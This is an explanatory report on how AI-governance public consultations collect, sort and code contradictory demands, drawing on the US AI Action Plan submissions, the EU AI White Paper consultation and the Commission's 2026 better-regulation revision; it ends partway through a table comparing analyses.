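# How public consultations on AI governance handle contradictory demands

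## What is a public consultation on AI rules?

A public consultation is a procedure in which a government or an international body asks outsiders for their views before it settles a policy. One of the largest on artificial intelligence opened on 6 February 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the American public what a national "AI Action Plan" should contain. Anyone could write in until 15 March. More than 10,000 submissions arrived from technology companies, universities, trade associations and many private individuals. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the government to protect the freedom to train models on copyrighted works, while more than 400 actors, directors and musicians asked it not to weaken copyright for the benefit of AI companies. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025 without a recommendation on copyright. It did not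 explain the omission, and no law required it to do so.

In this report, a submission is any written reply to a consultation, from a one-line web comment to a long position paper. The consulting body asks for views and writes the outcome document, which is the text the consultation is meant to inform, such as a law, guideline or declaration. A demand is a specific thing a submission asks for, such as a duty on developers to license their training data, rather than a general topic such as copyright.

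In *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, the administrative lawyer Levin (2025) summarises the usual case for consultation. Outside views correct an agency's blind spots, and people who lose from a rule accept it more readily when officials have weighed their arguments and given them reasons. How far people can insist that officials do this depends on the form of the consultation.

### What each form owes the people who reply

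The Action Plan exercise was a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an American agency asks the public questions. An RFI does not legally oblige the agency to answer the replies. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, issued a similar notice about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. NTIA chose to cite many of the submissions in the notes to its report.

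A binding federal rule normally must go through notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and, after considering them, issues the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that the agency must also "respond to significant comments". The Act does not explicitly state this duty, and Levin traces how it arose.

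The duty to respond to public comments began as a test that courts applied to finished rules. From the 1960s, agencies made more policy by rule, and courts reviewing those rules for arbitrariness wanted to see that officials had dealt with the main objections. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food-safety rule against a fish processor, in part because the agency had never answered a comment that the required heat would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell. The court held that questions of "cogent materiality" could not go completely unanswered. For decades, failing to respond mattered mainly because it could lose the agency a lawsuit. *Mortgage Bankers* made responding a required step in the procedure, even when nobody is likely to sue.

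The legal basis for the duty to respond to comments is a little odd, because the Court gave no argument for it and the case did not depend on it. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Court had told judges not to impose procedures that no statute or regulation contains, and the *Mortgage Bankers* opinion relied on that precedent to strike down a different judge-made requirement. Levin still considers the duty secure. Appeals courts have followed the Court's statement without hedging, four conservative justices relied on it in a later dissent, Congress had already written similar duties into narrower statutes, and the American Bar Association had wanted one in the Administrative Procedure Act since 1981. Justice Kavanaugh is the possible doubter, because as an appeals judge he objected to a related duty to disclose scientific data. Levin's prediction seems right, since support for the duty crosses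 the Court's usual divisions. But the duty is a stretch as a reading of the Act's text, and Levin concedes that the Court overrode the most natural reading.

An agency can ignore comments that have no bearing on its decision, and it can reject any demand if it gives a reason. The duty to respond to comments also applies only to binding rules. *Mortgage Bankers* concerned an interpretive rule, an agency's statement of how it reads its own regulations, and the Court held that agencies can reverse such statements without inviting public comment. The Action Plan, the NTIA report and the voluntary guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are not subject to notice and comment. A 2007 White House bulletin came closer to covering such documents by directing agencies to invite comments on economically significant guidance and to post responses.

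An EU treaty requires the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to carry out "broad consultations with parties concerned". The Commission set the detailed rules itself in its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) and an accompanying toolbox. The *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023; a newer edition dates from December 2025) describes two instruments. A call for evidence is a paper of three or four pages that sets out a problem and the possible solutions. When it stands alone, the public has four weeks to comment. A public consultation is a questionnaire of up to ten pages, open for 12 weeks and usually for 14 over the summer. Officials must run one whenever they prepare an impact assessment, the formal study of a proposal's likely effects, unless the subject is very technical.

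After a public consultation closes, European Commission officials have eight weeks to publish a factual summary, though that deadline is only indicative when responses are numerous. They then publish a synopsis report, which covers every consultation activity on the initiative and must explain how, and to what extent, the Commission took stakeholders' views into account. According to Markeviciute's *Better regulation*, an opinion piece from the consumer advocacy group Consumer Choice Center Europe, the guidelines also call for officials to explain why they did not take up certain suggestions. The Commission responds to the contributions as a whole and does not have to answer each respondent, whereas an American rulemaking agency must address each significant point and a court can strike down its rule over an unanswered comment. A disappointed European respondent can most easily complain to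 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies and makes non-binding recommendations.

British ministries fall between the two. No general statute governs their consultations, but judges have developed minimum standards. A ministry must consult while its proposals are still open to change, give enough information and time for an intelligent reply, and conscientiously consider the responses. A court can quash a decision that doesn't meet these standards.

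In a multi-stakeholder drafting group, participants comment on successive drafts of the outcome document. The EU used this form for the Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act. The Code describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, can comply with the Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and independent chairs wrote the drafts. The Act allows but does not require the Commission's AI Office to invite developers and national authorities to take part, and it says that civil society, academics and others may support the process. Participants could compare drafts to see whether a demand had been included, but they had no right to an explanation if it had not.

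At the United Nations, governments negotiate agreements and everyone else gives input. For the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that includes a chapter on AI, companies and civil society groups submitted papers and spoke at consultation sessions. Member states then settled the wording among themselves and adopted the compact in September 2024. Only states can hold up a UN text by objecting to it, and the UN does not have to respond to submissions or act on them.

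The main AI consultations of recent years span all of these forms except notice and comment. The counts below are rounded.

| Consultation | Open for replies | Submissions | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, White Paper on AI | Feb–June 2020 | 1,200 | Proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, interim report | Dec 2023–March 2024 | 250 | *Governing AI for Humanity*, Sept 2024 |
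| NTIA, open-weight models | Feb–March 2024 | 330 | Report to the President, July 2024 |
| NIST, misuse of powerful models | July–Sept 2024 | Several dozen | Second draft guidelines, Jan 2025 |
| European Commission, Code of Practice for GPAI models | July–Sept 2024, then successive drafts | 430 | Code of Practice, July 2025 |
| UK government, copyright and AI | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | 11,500 | Report to Parliament, March 2026 |
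| White House, AI Action Plan | Feb–March 2025 | 10,000 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |

### The path of a submission

A consultation begins when the consulting body writes the questions, and by then much is already settled. The White House asked which policy actions would keep the United States dominant in AI and spare private companies needlessly burdensome requirements. Respondents who wanted stricter requirements could still write in, but the White House had not asked for such proposals. The British copyright consultation laid out four options, from leaving the law alone to a broad exception for AI training, and ministers named the one they preferred. Respondents who wanted a levy on AI developers to pay artists had to raise it in free text.

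Closed questions limit the results further, because only the listed answers can be turned into percentages. Markeviciute, from a group sceptical of new regulation, complains that the Commission's questionnaire on the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, offered many questions and answers to people who agreed that new rules were needed and very few to people who did not. *Safeguarding democratic lawmaking* (2026), by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations that usually wants stronger rules, similarly lists leading questions and limited room for qualitative input among the Commission's persistent failings. The fault is probably real, since organisations that disagree about the policy both object to it.

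The next step is to collect responses. The White House took submissions by email. The Commission uses a web portal called "Have Your Say", where respondents fill in the questionnaire and can also submit position papers and letters. Officials then screen the responses. Under the Commission's toolbox, they must remove abusive or off-topic comments, record each removal and the grounds for it, and give the number removed in the synopsis report. Screening can also involve deciding how to handle duplicates, which matters a great deal when one organiser has prompted thousands of identical submissions.

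Staff, contractors or software then code the submissions, assigning each one, or passages in it, to categories so that they can be counted and compared. They work from a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for applying them. The Commission also has its own rules for analysing the data. Officials write a summary from the coded material. A demand that fits no category can be lost at this stage, before anyone with the power to grant it has seen it.

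The people who draft the outcome document often work from the summary and a handful of the longer submissions, along with meetings with companies, instructions from ministers and negotiations with other departments. Many studies have examined the separate question of whether agencies change their rules after comments. Publishing the submissions is usually the last step, but the White House released those for its AI Action Plan in April 2025, three months before the plan. Publication lets outsiders compare the demands with the result.

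### The Commission's 2026 revision

The Commission has been changing its part of this system, and it consulted on the change through a four-week call for evidence from 7 January to 4 February (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier*, 2026). The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), published on 28 April, reports 288 submissions, including 122 from business associations and companies and 65 from non-governmental organisations.

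Under the new approach, the Commission will try to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire. It will also run targeted consultations with selected groups where it thinks they are necessary. It may shorten the standard 12-week period for a questionnaire by up to six weeks when it also consults in other ways, and where possible it will exclude the main holidays from the consultation period. Respondents will get an automatic message when the summary is published.

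The Commission has a separate procedure for urgent proposals, under which it will "in principle" still issue a call for evidence. In exceptional cases, the Commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive even the call, and officials must then publish a supporting analysis within three months after the proposal. Grounds for urgency include crises, legal deadlines and a "political context" that creates a need for urgent action.

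The consultation produced contradictory demands. Respondents complained that consultations were repetitive and overlapping, and the Commission gives this as its reason for consulting only once. EDRi asked for longer consultation periods, and by Markeviciute's account a large majority of respondents, including industry, wanted to keep the existing tools at full strength. The Commission reported that stakeholders wanted its tools strengthened, then presented the shorter timetable as an improvement.

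EDRi's *European Commission’s plans will lead to worse regulations* (2026) warned of worse lawmaking in February, before the April text. In April the network wrote that urgency had become a "blank check" for avoiding safeguards. In June it joined more than 50 organisations in an open letter against the published plan, epicenter.works' *A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it* (2026). The signatories argue that the definition of urgency is too vague to constrain anyone. They also object to targeted formats such as "reality checks", to which they say the Commission mostly invites only businesses. Alberto Alemanno argues in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that replacing the full questionnaire with a call for evidence may fall short of the "broad consultations" the treaty requires, because a call for evidence does not require officials to hear a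 representative range of people. Concern extends beyond campaigners for stricter rules to EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, which published *Speed Over Substance* (2026).

The Commission rejects the charge. The Good Lobby's *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026), an account by one of the letter's signatories, quotes an official's reply that "no single group can dominate policymaking" and that targeted formats complement public consultation. The official also promises more impact assessments than before. The most useful outside judgment probably comes from the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who had already found procedural shortcomings in three urgent proposals. In *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she concluded that the plan was too general to show whether urgent lawmaking would be inclusive, and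 she questioned whether calls for evidence would ensure enough engagement. The wording supports her conclusion, since the Commission says only that it "will strive" to consult once and will assess the impact of urgent proposals "where feasible". The Commission has since issued a new handbook, which the environmental law group ClientEarth, in a statement quoted by Penfrat (2026), says "weakens scrutiny" and "sidelines independent expertise".

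For AI, the effect could be good or bad. An open call for evidence gives respondents more freedom than a leading questionnaire to raise demands that officials had not thought of. But it gives them less time to respond, and free-text answers are harder to count, so the results would depend more on whoever classifies the answers. Digital law is one of twelve fields that the Commission plans to re-examine in 2026 and 2027, and consultations on changes to the AI Act would fall under the new rules.

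## How do the demands contradict one another?

Anyone classifying consultation replies has to decide when two demands conflict. Some demands that sound opposed can easily go into one law, while others that use the same words would need opposite rules. The replies to the 2025 Action Plan request include many examples of both. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the replies closely and used a language model to sort the full set. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compiled quotations from companies, think tanks and trade groups.

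### Demands that exclude each other

The demands conflict clearly over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, the most capable ones. Meta complained that divergent state laws were creating an "unworkable regulatory environment". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, pointed instead to state legislatures that had begun to address questions of fairness. Congress can narrow this dispute by choosing which state laws to override. Google's request, for instance, would probably have spared a state law on hiring software. But one side would still lose on each law.

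The demands on copyright also contradict one another, because a developer either needs permission to train on a given article or does not. OpenAI based its request on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, objected to developers training on its members' work without permission.

Technology companies also disagreed among themselves, most sharply over open-weight models. IBM argued that open weights let a larger community find and fix bias and vulnerabilities, and that overly restrictive regulation would "only slow our ability to win this technological race". Meta called open-source AI the foundation of American leadership, urged the government to support the export of open models, and opposed export controls on their weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked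 for tighter export controls on computing hardware and for export restrictions on "certain model weights". It also wanted treaties with countries where chip smuggling is likely, and a requirement that developers test their systems for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI poses them.

Carvão and colleagues attribute such differences to business model, size and perceived strategic advantage. That explanation fits here, since Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while Anthropic sold access to Claude and did not release its weights.

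Only part of the dispute is a true contradiction. A government cannot restrict the export of a model's weights and also let the developer post them for anyone to download. It can require testing and still allow publication, unless a failed test bars it. The testing demand conflicts more directly with the position of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that wanted the government to punish harmful uses and rejected compliance regimes "based on the math that an engineer uses". The export dispute would narrow if officials restricted only the most capable models, which Anthropic's word "certain" allows.

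The sides on open models did not match the usual division between industry and its critics. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, agreed with IBM and Meta that restricting open models now would not improve public safety. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said the country needed both. Carvão and colleagues place Amazon beside Anthropic as wary of openness, but the evidence is thin, since the Amazon passage they quote concerns how AI can support cyber defence and takes no position on open models.

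### Demands that compete for the same staff, money or time

Many demands conflict only when someone has to draw up a budget. Several of these concerned the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the institute and to build up rigorous testing of powerful models for national security risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted the institute to write the basic standards for AI governance and to take a leading role in international work on open-source safety. OpenAI suggested turning it into a "front door" through which AI companies would deal with the whole federal government. CDT wanted NIST to assess how effective and fair AI systems are.

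An institute with enough people could do all of this, but in practice its staff would have to choose, because a specialist who spends the year on biological weapons tests cannot also spend it measuring discrimination in lending software. None of these respondents asked officials to reject another's demand, so a reader who looks only for disagreement would miss this conflict over staff time.

The demands also conflict over timing. Several respondents to the Action Plan request wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to do scenario planning before imposing new controls and to consult companies more. Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stressed that stopping chip smuggling was urgent. More planning and consultation would usually make the bureau act later.

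Rating questions hide conflicts over limited resources especially well, because respondents can rate everything highly without giving anything up. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*, most respondents to the Commission's 2020 White Paper consultation rated its proposed support measures as important or very important. Skills came first, followed by research and innovation, and then public-private partnerships. These ratings give a rough order of preference but don't show how respondents would divide a budget.

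### One word, several demands

Google, IBM, EFF and the News/Media Alliance all supported transparency in their Action Plan submissions. Google meant technical reports and model cards, which are short public descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. It opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets or give malicious users "a roadmap" around a model's safeguards. IBM favoured voluntary documentation. The technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, wanted records of data sources and algorithms that would let users and oversight bodies trace how a system reached its result. EFF wanted the public to be able to comment on government purchases of AI tools, and the News/Media Alliance wanted publishers to know when and how AI-generated content used their journalism.

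A government could grant Google's version of transparency, truthfully report that it had acted on the issue, and give the other groups nothing they had asked for. Carvão and colleagues ran into this problem and had to instruct their language model to look at what each respondent wanted transparency for.

Supporters of "risk-based" AI regulation may want a new law for all sectors or may be hoping to avoid one. In its White Paper, the European Commission used the idea for a proposed law with mandatory requirements. An AI system would count as high-risk if it was used both in a sector where significant risks were likely and in a way that made them likely. Microsoft and IBM also supported risk-based regulation, but they meant sector-specific rules that build on existing American law.

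For Meta, "open" meant open weights. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted researchers to publish their findings openly and also wanted support for open-source models. Carvão and colleagues also discuss the Global Data Alliance, a trade association, under the heading of openness, although it wanted countries to let companies move data across borders. Officials could meet that demand in full and still ban open-weight models.

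### Two incompatible requests from one respondent

Sometimes a single submission contains contradictory demands. CNAS wanted stronger action against the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and it also wanted the United States to remain at the frontier of open-source models. Chip controls are meant to keep Chinese developers behind, but those developers can download an American open model on the day it is released. The government can adopt both measures, but it cannot keep the most capable American models from China if they are openly released.

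The CNAS position has a reasonable defence. Chinese companies would still need chips to run a downloaded model for millions of users and to train its successor, and CNAS worried that developing countries would otherwise adopt Chinese models with authoritarian values built in. On that view, the benefit of wide adoption outweighs the capability those companies would gain. But officials who accept both requests still have to decide which one takes priority when a particular model is ready for release.

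The News/Media Alliance made two requests that are hard, but not impossible, to combine. It wanted measures to reduce the dominance of the largest technology companies, and it wanted developers to enter licensing agreements with publishers. But the largest companies can most easily afford licences. Collective licensing on terms that small developers could meet might reduce the tension.

### What 1,216 respondents told the Commission

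These examples come mostly from organisations with policy staff and were chosen by people looking for contrasts. The consultation on the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) allows a more systematic comparison, because respondents answered the same questions. Its survey covered support for AI, options for regulating it, and safety and liability. Of the 60 questions, 42 had predefined answers, and the other 18 drew 6,667 free-text answers. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) analysed these free-text answers and 408 position papers for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

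Three political scientists later used the predefined answers to compare what businesses and other organisations wanted. Starting from 1,216 contributions, they removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. That left 505, of which 201 came from companies and business associations.

Respondents had already rated each item from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), so the researchers did not need to code any text. They averaged six answers into a score for concern about AI, covering dangers to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable actions, difficulty in obtaining compensation, and inaccuracy. Six more answers gave a score for regulatory stringency, covering mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and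 safety. The researchers then used regression models to estimate the average score for each type of respondent.

| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

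Every group was worried and supported mandatory requirements, with overall averages of 4.3 for concern and 4.5 for support. Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules. This gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. From the weakest sector to the strongest, the predicted business score fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 for concern and from about 4.4 to 4.1 for stringency. Technology companies seemed somewhat less worried than other businesses, though the evidence was weak, and they were no more opposed to requirements.

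The differences held when each question was tested separately and when organisations based in Belgium, where many lobby groups have their offices, were left out. Whether they measure conflict is less clear. The researchers assumed that the main dispute was between innovation and protection, but the questions they used did not make respondents give up one for the other. A company that rates human oversight at 4 and a charity that rates it at 5 may want incompatible arrangements despite their similar ratings.

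The written comments suggest that some demands conflicted. PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted external body to check compliance and rejected self-regulation. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". The scores probably understate how far apart these respondents were.

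Respondents to the consultation chose to take part, and nobody knows the full population of interested organisations, so the researchers were cautious about generalising beyond the participants. For much of the analysis, they put all businesses in one group and all other respondents in another. The second group included some public authorities, although the study was about non-state actors. The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT made AI rules a subject of wide public debate.

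Disagreement was clearer when the Commission asked what form the rules should take. Science|Business reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought changes to existing legislation could deal with the problem, and 3% considered current law sufficient. Wahl's *Commission* (2020), a notice in the EU law journal eucrim, reports that 42.5% favoured limiting new rules to high-risk uses and 30.6% were sceptical. Among industry and business respondents, 54.6% favoured the limit.

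The Commission described the respondents behind the last figure as agreeing to limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications. A company that wanted no new law at all could agree to that to keep any new law narrow, so Science|Business went too far in concluding that a slim majority of companies wanted new legislation for high-risk AI.

*Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) reports lower figures than the Commission, with just over 37% supporting a new framework and 37.66% supporting the limit to high-risk applications. Its percentages seem to be shares of all 1,216 contributions, whereas the Commission left out blank answers. If so, the ratio between the two sets of figures implies that about one in nine respondents skipped these questions.

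The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposed AI Act, describes respondents as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That is accurate, since 75% wanted either a new framework or changes to existing law, but it merges two groups who disagreed about whether to create a new framework, as the Commission was proposing. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) goes further and describes the new legal framework as "supported by the results of the public consultation", although fewer than half of respondents had chosen one.

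Grozdanovski and De Cooman make the harsher charge that the Commission had already settled on its approach and wrote the proposal in spite of the evidence. Their best point is that the free-text answers leaned towards rules for particular sectors, while the proposal was horizontal, meaning that one law covers all sectors. But they give no count of those answers, and they could not obtain the attached position papers. They also tend to treat "horizontal" and "blanket" as synonyms. A horizontal law that imposes its heavy duties only on high-risk systems is not blanket regulation of all AI, and part of the opposition they describe was to blanket regulation.

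Their complaint about the definition of "high-risk" is weaker. They stress that only 21.63% of respondents agreed with the White Paper's definition, but 63.08% gave no answer and just 4.52% disagreed, so supporters outnumbered opponents by almost five to one.

A later consultation on the Commission's policy options produced a different balance of views. By Grozdanovski and De Cooman's count, about 45% of its 131 comments supported mandatory requirements only for high-risk systems. Companies and business associations sent roughly two thirds of the comments, which may explain part of the difference.

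### When majorities contradict each other

The Commission proposed a new law whose mandatory requirements applied mainly to high-risk systems. In the consultation, 37% of respondents wanted a new framework and 38% wanted requirements limited to high-risk systems. Adding these figures together doesn't show that the package was popular, because the share who wanted both could be anywhere from zero to about 37%.

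The combined answers to linked questions can even contradict one another. Suppose a consultation receives 300 submissions, split equally among three groups, and asks three yes/no questions. Must developers of powerful closed models pass an outside safety test before release? Should open-weight and closed models follow the same rules? Must developers of powerful open-weight models pass the test too?

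| Invented group | Test closed models? | Same rules for both? | Test open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 consumer groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 academic researchers | Yes | No | No |
| 100 software companies | No | Yes | No |
| Majority answer | Yes (200) | Yes (200) | No (200) |

Each group's demands are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The consumer groups want all models tested. The researchers want only closed models tested because they think public scrutiny is already enough for open-weight models. The companies want no mandatory tests and equal treatment for both kinds of model. The majority answers therefore require officials to test closed models, treat open-weight models the same way, and leave open-weight models untested.

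The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed a similar problem in courts where several judges vote on the separate points of a case. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. For questions linked like these, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual answers, counts everyone equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only the answers to that question.

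In the example, officials can resolve the contradiction only by overruling a majority. If they accept the majority's answers to the first two questions and deduce the third, they must test open-weight models against the wishes of 200 respondents. If they follow the majority against testing open-weight models, they must give up either equal treatment or the tests for closed models. Whichever they choose, they can cite a two-thirds majority for most of the resulting policy.

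This applies less fully to consultations than to votes, because no rule obliges officials to follow the majority on any question, and the majorities depend on who happened to write in. If another 100 software companies had written in, the first majority in the example would have been a tie. Officials can also read each submission as a whole, see that each of the three groups holds a coherent position, and choose among those positions on their merits.

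The dilemma matters when drafters work from a summary that reports the answers question by question. Such a summary does not show which answers came from the same respondent, so a text that follows the most popular answer to each question may match nobody's position. The 2020 results do not prove that this happened with the AI Act, because neither a new framework nor the high-risk limit had a majority among all respondents. The Commission published the individual answers as a data file, so anyone can count how many respondents chose each combination.

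## How are submissions sorted and coded?

Officials must decide which replies to count, which respondents to group together and what each reply asks for before they can report what most respondents want. Careful people make these decisions differently and can find different majorities in the same submissions.

### The Commission's procedure

Tool #54 of the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023) contains instructions for sorting and coding submissions. Officials first check which replies are eligible. They delete any that arrived before the consultation opened, since these are usually tests of the questionnaire. They can accept a reply that is a few hours late if the sender had a good reason. If a reply arrives long after the deadline, the department in charge decides whether to include it, discard it or discuss it separately in the synopsis report. Officials may also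 check implausible entries, such as one from a private individual who claims to represent a national government.

Next they look for duplicates, meaning entries with identical answers to every question. They remove the obvious ones, such as a form somebody sent twice, and leave doubtful ones in place because a few extra entries hardly affect the result. They should also work out how much the duplicates matter. If duplicates make up 90% of the replies, deleting them changes what the consultation appears to show.

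Many identical replies may be a sign of a campaign. The Commission's rule of thumb is to look for at least ten replies with the same answers to all the closed questions. Officials still have to use judgment, because ten matching replies from very different kinds of people, out of 10,000 replies to a short questionnaire, are probably a coincidence. Campaigns are harder to find in open questions, where respondents write their own text, because supporters often paste in a standard paragraph and change a few words. The Commission has software called CODA for finding such passages. It also advises officials to search the web for organisers' suggested answers while the consultation is open, since organisers may later take them down.

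Officials then analyse the campaign replies separately and report how many people joined and what they wanted. But identical campaign replies also fit the definition of duplicates, and the Commission lets the department take "a business decision" on whether to remove them. So identical letters from 400 people could be reported as a campaign in one consultation and removed as duplicates in another.

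For closed questions, the Commission considers an overall percentage of little use until officials break it down by type of respondent. In its example, 74% of industry respondents but only 32% of citizens find a law beneficial. It says officials should give the number of replies beside each percentage and avoid percentages when they have fewer than 100 replies. They should also show each result both as a share of all respondents and as a share of those who answered the question. The difference between these two shares probably explains the conflicting White Paper percentages.

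The Commission advises against weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the totals match the population, because respondents choose to take part and officials rarely know enough about them to calculate sensible weights. Officials who need representative opinion should commission a survey. Yet the Commission also recommends a "stakeholder credibility test", which covers how long an organisation has existed, how well it knows the subject, whom it represents, how useful its past contributions were and how seriously others take it. A new association of illustrators would do badly on several of these points, even if its members understood the problem well.

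There is much less advice on open questions. In the simplest approach, officials sort the replies by type of respondent, read each group's answers quickly and note the two or three points that recur most. The Commission warns that answers to open questions are highly prone to bias and says that systematic analysis helps to prevent it. But Tool #54 has no model codebook and does not require officials to check whether two readers would classify a reply the same way.

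### A worked example

Suppose the Commission asks whether developers of general-purpose AI models should publish a list of the works they used for training, and 1,000 replies arrive. Officials delete six tests from before the opening date and set aside four replies that arrived three weeks late, to be mentioned in the synopsis report. They also remove 30 duplicates from people who submitted twice, which leaves 960. They then find 400 replies that give the same answers to every closed question and repeat, in the comment box, a paragraph that a writers' union had posted on its website. They treat these as a campaign and analyse the other 560 by group.

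| Invented group | Yes | No | No answer | Yes, as a share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens (200) | 120 | 40 | 40 | 75% |
| Companies and business associations (240) | 60 | 170 | 10 | 26% |
| Charities, academics and public authorities (120) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| All replies outside the campaign (560) | 260 | 230 | 70 | 53% |
| Campaign (400) | 400 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Officials could truthfully put support for the list at 46%, 53%, 69% or 74%. Only the two higher figures include the campaign. Within each pair, the lower figure includes people who skipped the question in the total. Under Tool #54, officials should report that 260 of the 490 people who answered wanted the list, that 170 of 230 businesses did not, and that a campaign with 400 supporters did. If officials had removed the campaign replies as duplicates, all 400 union supporters would have counted as one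 person.

Officials are most likely to miss minority views in answers to open-ended questions. Suppose 100 businesses wrote comments and most complained about cost and trade secrets, but eight small companies wanted the list because it would help them show customers that their own data was licensed. An official who noted only the two or three most frequent points would leave out those eight, although they are the best evidence of a split among businesses.

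Breaking responses down by group can mislead. Di Porto, Fantozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Mining EU consultations through AI*, compared the texts of 830 responses on the EU's AI Act, Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. Small and medium-sized companies wrote quite dissimilar texts on all three laws, although the Commission put them in one opinion group. The same was true of citizens and consumer associations on the Digital Services Act. Di Porto and colleagues argue that such grouping can make a view look like the majority's when it is not, and they want the Commission to use the same method for all its consultations.

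Submissions probably do need to be coded by a consistent method, but measuring how similar their wording is can't show how far the companies disagreed. Two firms may ask for the same exemption in quite different words, or use nearly identical wording to take opposite sides on a rule. Someone would have to read the submissions to find out which had happened.

### Three readings of the Action Plan submissions

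After the White House released the 10,068 submissions on its AI Action Plan, several outside teams sorted them. Carvão and colleagues at Harvard used a language model to divide them into three groups: 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

The three category names have unusual meanings here. "Big Tech" was a fixed list of 16 companies, including Uber, Verizon and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. "Small Tech" covered every other technology company, plus venture capital firms. "Civil Society" covered everyone else, including individuals, universities, charities, governments, all trade associations, and large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase. The model's instructions also listed Boeing there, so two of the largest American defence contractors were in different categories.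 Even trade associations made up entirely of technology companies counted as civil society. The model had put one of these under Big Tech, and the researchers moved it by hand.

The model also gave each submission up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The researchers had developed these labels in earlier work on AI governance, and none describes a person who simply wants less AI. That gap shows in the 463 civil society replies for which the model found no valid second label. Many of these dismissed AI as overhyped or described its use of creative work as theft, and some wanted development to stop.

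Another rule probably inflated the number of comments labeled as coming from national security hawks. The researchers told the model to apply that label if a comment stressed American AI leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to keep the United States dominant, so respondents could get the label by repeating the question's wording.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted to build a searchable database of policy ideas. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), it counted 9,313 submissions from individuals and 721 from organisations. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the organisations' submissions, an average of between six and seven each, and sorted them into 20 topics. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property.

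The IFP count of 9,313 individuals and Harvard's count of 9,318 members of civil society are close only by coincidence. Harvard's figure includes several hundred organisations and leaves out the individuals whose comments the model discarded.

The two teams also disagreed about what counts as a serious reply. IFP judged over 90% of the individual submissions, more than 8,300 replies, to be extremely short and without substance. Harvard discarded 485 in total, including a request to "bring some data centers to Utah", which is a clear demand that the government could help meet.

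Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan did a third analysis, for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They excluded individuals and looked for trends in 755 submissions from organisations. Subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from the total also leaves 755, so they may have started from the same split. They reported trends without totals, using phrases such as "countless calls" and "numerous organizations".

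| Team | Submissions behind the result | What the team coded | What "the public" appears to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues | 9,583, of which 97% were "civil society" | Up to two worldviews per submission | Fairness, accountability and democratic safeguards |
| IFP | 721 from organisations | 4,784 recommendations in 20 topics | Standards and regulation, infrastructure, rules on data and intellectual property |
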